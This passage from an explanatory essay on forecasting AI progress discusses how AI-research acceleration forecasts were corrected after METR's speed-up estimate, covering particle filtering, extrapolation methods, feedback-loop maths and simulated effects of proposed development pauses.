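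This calculation uses simpler equations than the AI Futures Model, so it can't show what went wrong there. It does show that the August forecast depended heavily on how much AI was already helping, for which the available measurements ranged from 1.04 to 4. A better measurement would probably have reduced the surprise without any change to the equations. The figure that now looks closest came from a staff survey, which forecasters had good reasons to distrust.

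Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the shift towards earlier dates is correct but that much of it should have come months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that a small difference in acceleration can change the dates greatly.

Naam thinks forecasts like these are far too optimistic. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario's figure for the length of task AI can do with 80% success is 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. Impossible tasks could explain much of this gap too. He also uses the old scenario, and the November correction depends on the speed of research instead of the length of tasks. His comparison is still relevant to the correction because benchmark scores are a large part of METR's evidence that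 research sped up.

### Simpler extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues also forecast the superhuman AI researcher with several methods that need no full simulation.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rising share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up gained per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
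| Use a simple feedback model by Davidson, if software alone can drive accelerating progress | During 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The straight line for research taste gives July or September, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty in the parameters. The filtered simulations give an earlier date because they include the further acceleration from automating more research and usually start from better research taste. In the median surviving simulation, AI already matched a median human researcher in September 2026.

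That second reason is useful because someone can check it. Halstead reported in August that preliminary results from P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste, but only on tasks whose answers can be verified. METR's November update points the other way, because METR staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. Careful tests of research taste could show whether the surviving simulations describe the present correctly. Vonich and Hakim did a similar check when they used Pangu-Weather to test corrections made for GraphCast.

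The dates in the table span about 17 months. Their closeness is only limited reassurance, because most of the methods use the same measurements of progress at Anthropic, and an error in those measurements would move several of the dates together.

### A particle filter with one observation

Keeping the simulations that match an observation resembles a particle filter, a method of data assimilation. Calling it one is an interpretation. A particle filter starts with many simulations, called particles, each with its own state and parameters. When an observation arrives, the forecaster gives each particle a weight:

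weight ∝ exp(−(observed − simulated)² / 2σ²)

where σ is the typical error of the observation. The forecaster then discards most of the low-weight particles, copies the high-weight ones, and runs them all forward to the next observation. A Kalman filter moves a simulation towards the data. A particle filter leaves each simulation as it is and changes how much it counts, so it can cope with equations that curve sharply or have several possible outcomes.

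The November correction amounts to one step of this process, or two with the May observation. Its weights are close to all or nothing, because it drops simulations that don't match 1.7. No published Kalman or particle filter for AI progress seems to exist, so this may be the nearest example. In August, Halstead had similarly reweighted his simulations to fit his own overall forecast for an automated coder, though that forecast was a judgement rather than an observation.

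The correction depends heavily on how much error the forecaster assumes in the observation. Suppose 90% of a forecaster's simulations have AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in November, 7% have 1.5 and 3% have 1.8, and the observed factor is 1.7.

| Simulated speed-up | Share before | Share after, if σ = 0.1 | Share after, if σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 90% | 0% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 34% | 12% |
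| 1.8 | 3% | 66% | 6% |

The slow simulations disappear from the forecast if the error is 0.1, but still make up more than four-fifths of it if the error is 0.4. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up corresponds to an AI speed-up of 1.2 to 2.6, without counting uncertainty about the 80%. The larger error is therefore more realistic, and February 2027 is best read as a forecast for the case where METR's central estimate is about right. Lifland and colleagues attach the same condition to their comparison with *AI 2027*.

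Because of the redactions, outsiders have little basis for choosing σ.

### When few simulations survive

If a forecaster starts with 10,000 simulations and 4% of them match an observation, 400 are left, which is enough for a fairly stable median. If a second observation keeps 4% of those, about 16 are left, and the forecast rests on a few simulations that happened to match. If a third also keeps 4%, the expected number left is 0.64, so there is probably nothing to forecast with.

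More computing power can fix this when there are only a few observations. But the number of simulations needed grows exponentially with the number of independent observations, just as the weather record needed to find a good analogue grows with the number of independent variables. Weather centres assimilate millions of observations every 12 hours, so a basic particle filter would be impractical for them. It suits AI forecasters much better because they have only a handful of observations.

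A wrong model is a more serious problem, because filtering can only choose among futures that the model can produce. Suppose Anthropic's speed-up was a one-off gain from starting large-scale reasoning training late, as Nostalgebraist suggested. If every simulation that reaches 1.7 does so through AI automating research, all the simulations that pass the filter will keep accelerating. The forecast will then give rapid acceleration a very high probability, even though a one-off gain would explain the observation equally well. If the speed-up is still 1.7 in May 2027, few or no simulations may match, and the forecaster will learn only then that the model was missing something.

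A surprising observation should also reduce trust in the model itself. Suppose someone is 70% confident in the model, which gives a result a 4% chance, and thinks the result would have a 30% chance if the model were wrong. After seeing the result, that person's confidence in the model should be

0.7 × 0.04 / (0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.24

or 24%. Filtering the simulations leaves this step out, since it assumes throughout that one of them is right. The 70% and 30% are invented for the example, but the 4% is the most that Kokotajlo's version allowed. The authors did give weight to evidence from outside the model, which offers some protection against this mistake.

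Weather centres handle imperfect models by adding random errors to the equations, like the errors Q describes in weak-constraint 4D-Var. An AI forecaster could do the same by letting each simulation's rate of progress jump occasionally for reasons the model doesn't explain. More simulations would survive, and the range of dates would be wider.

### Why early data can't measure the feedback

Even with the right equations, the strength of the feedback is hard to measure early on. Let A be the efficiency of algorithms, starting at 1, and let its growth rate depend on its own level:

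d(ln A)/dt = Aᵇ

If b is positive, better algorithms speed up further progress. If b is negative, ideas get harder to find faster than AI can help, and progress slows. At b = 0 growth is exponential. For any other value, the solution is

A(t) = (1 − bt)^(−1/b)

| Years | b = −0.1 | b = 0 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 6.19 | 7.39 | 9.31 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 20.1 | 35.4 |
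| 6 | 110 | 403 | 9,540 |

After one year the two outer columns differ by 11%, which is less than the error in most estimates of algorithmic efficiency. After six years they differ by a factor of 87. With b = 0.1 the formula gives infinite efficiency after ten years, which can't happen, so some limit missing from the equation must apply before then.

A better estimate of the starting level wouldn't help much. If A starts at 1.1 and b is 0.1, a forecaster who assumes that A starts at 1 will be 21% too low after six years. A forecaster who knows the starting level but assumes that b is 0 will be too low by a factor of 24.

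Measuring the speed of progress directly helps more. After one year the growth rate is 1.11 with b = 0.1 and 0.91 with b = −0.1, a difference of 22%, which is twice the difference in level. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is such a measurement, but its range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to detect a 22% difference. Repeating the measurement for several years would separate the two cases, but much of the divergence would have happened by then.

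### Davidson's update, stage by stage

After METR's report, Davidson worked through the feedback loop by hand. He considered separately how soon AI will fully automate AI research and whether progress will then keep accelerating with computing power held constant, two questions that the filtered simulations combine. He moved strongly towards an earlier date for full automation, because AI was better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

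In his loop, more capable AI adds research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable.

He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in ECI scores came with a big increase in labour. The second stage looks stronger too, though experiments could still run short of computing power later, which he always considered the more plausible version of the worry. Some algorithms may also become useful, or even discoverable, only with larger training runs, in which case extra labour can't replace computation. He revised the third stage up only a little, because he attributes some of the recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, to progress being easier than expected.

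Whether the loop accelerates depends on all three stages multiplied together. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency gives two doublings of research labour, each doubling of labour gives half a doubling of research effort, and each doubling of effort gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency, the value in Davidson's 2023 model. The product is

2 × 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.25

Each round of improvement is then larger than the last, and b is positive. If a shortage of experiments lowers the middle number to 0.3, the product falls to 0.75 and b is negative, even though the first stage is unchanged. These numbers are illustrative, and Davidson gives none for the first two stages. He concludes that successive improvements could grow or shrink, and he is less confident of acceleration than the AI Futures Project seems to be. Even without acceleration, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress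 two to three times as fast.

### Estimating the effect of a delay

Forecasters can also use the model to answer questions that a fitted curve can't. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting periods before companies use a new model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026) used the group's model to simulate such policies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

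| Policy | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 60–90 days before using each improved model for AI research | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Wait 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Amodei had also announced a six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate.

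All of these figures are medians of wide distributions, from a model whose forecasts had been badly wrong a few weeks earlier. The difference between two runs of the same model can be more reliable than either run's date, because an error in the starting state moves both dates in the same direction. An error in the strength of the feedback doesn't cancel, since the feedback determines how much progress a company loses by waiting. Nobody will be able to check the estimated delays directly, because at most one of the compared scenarios will happen.
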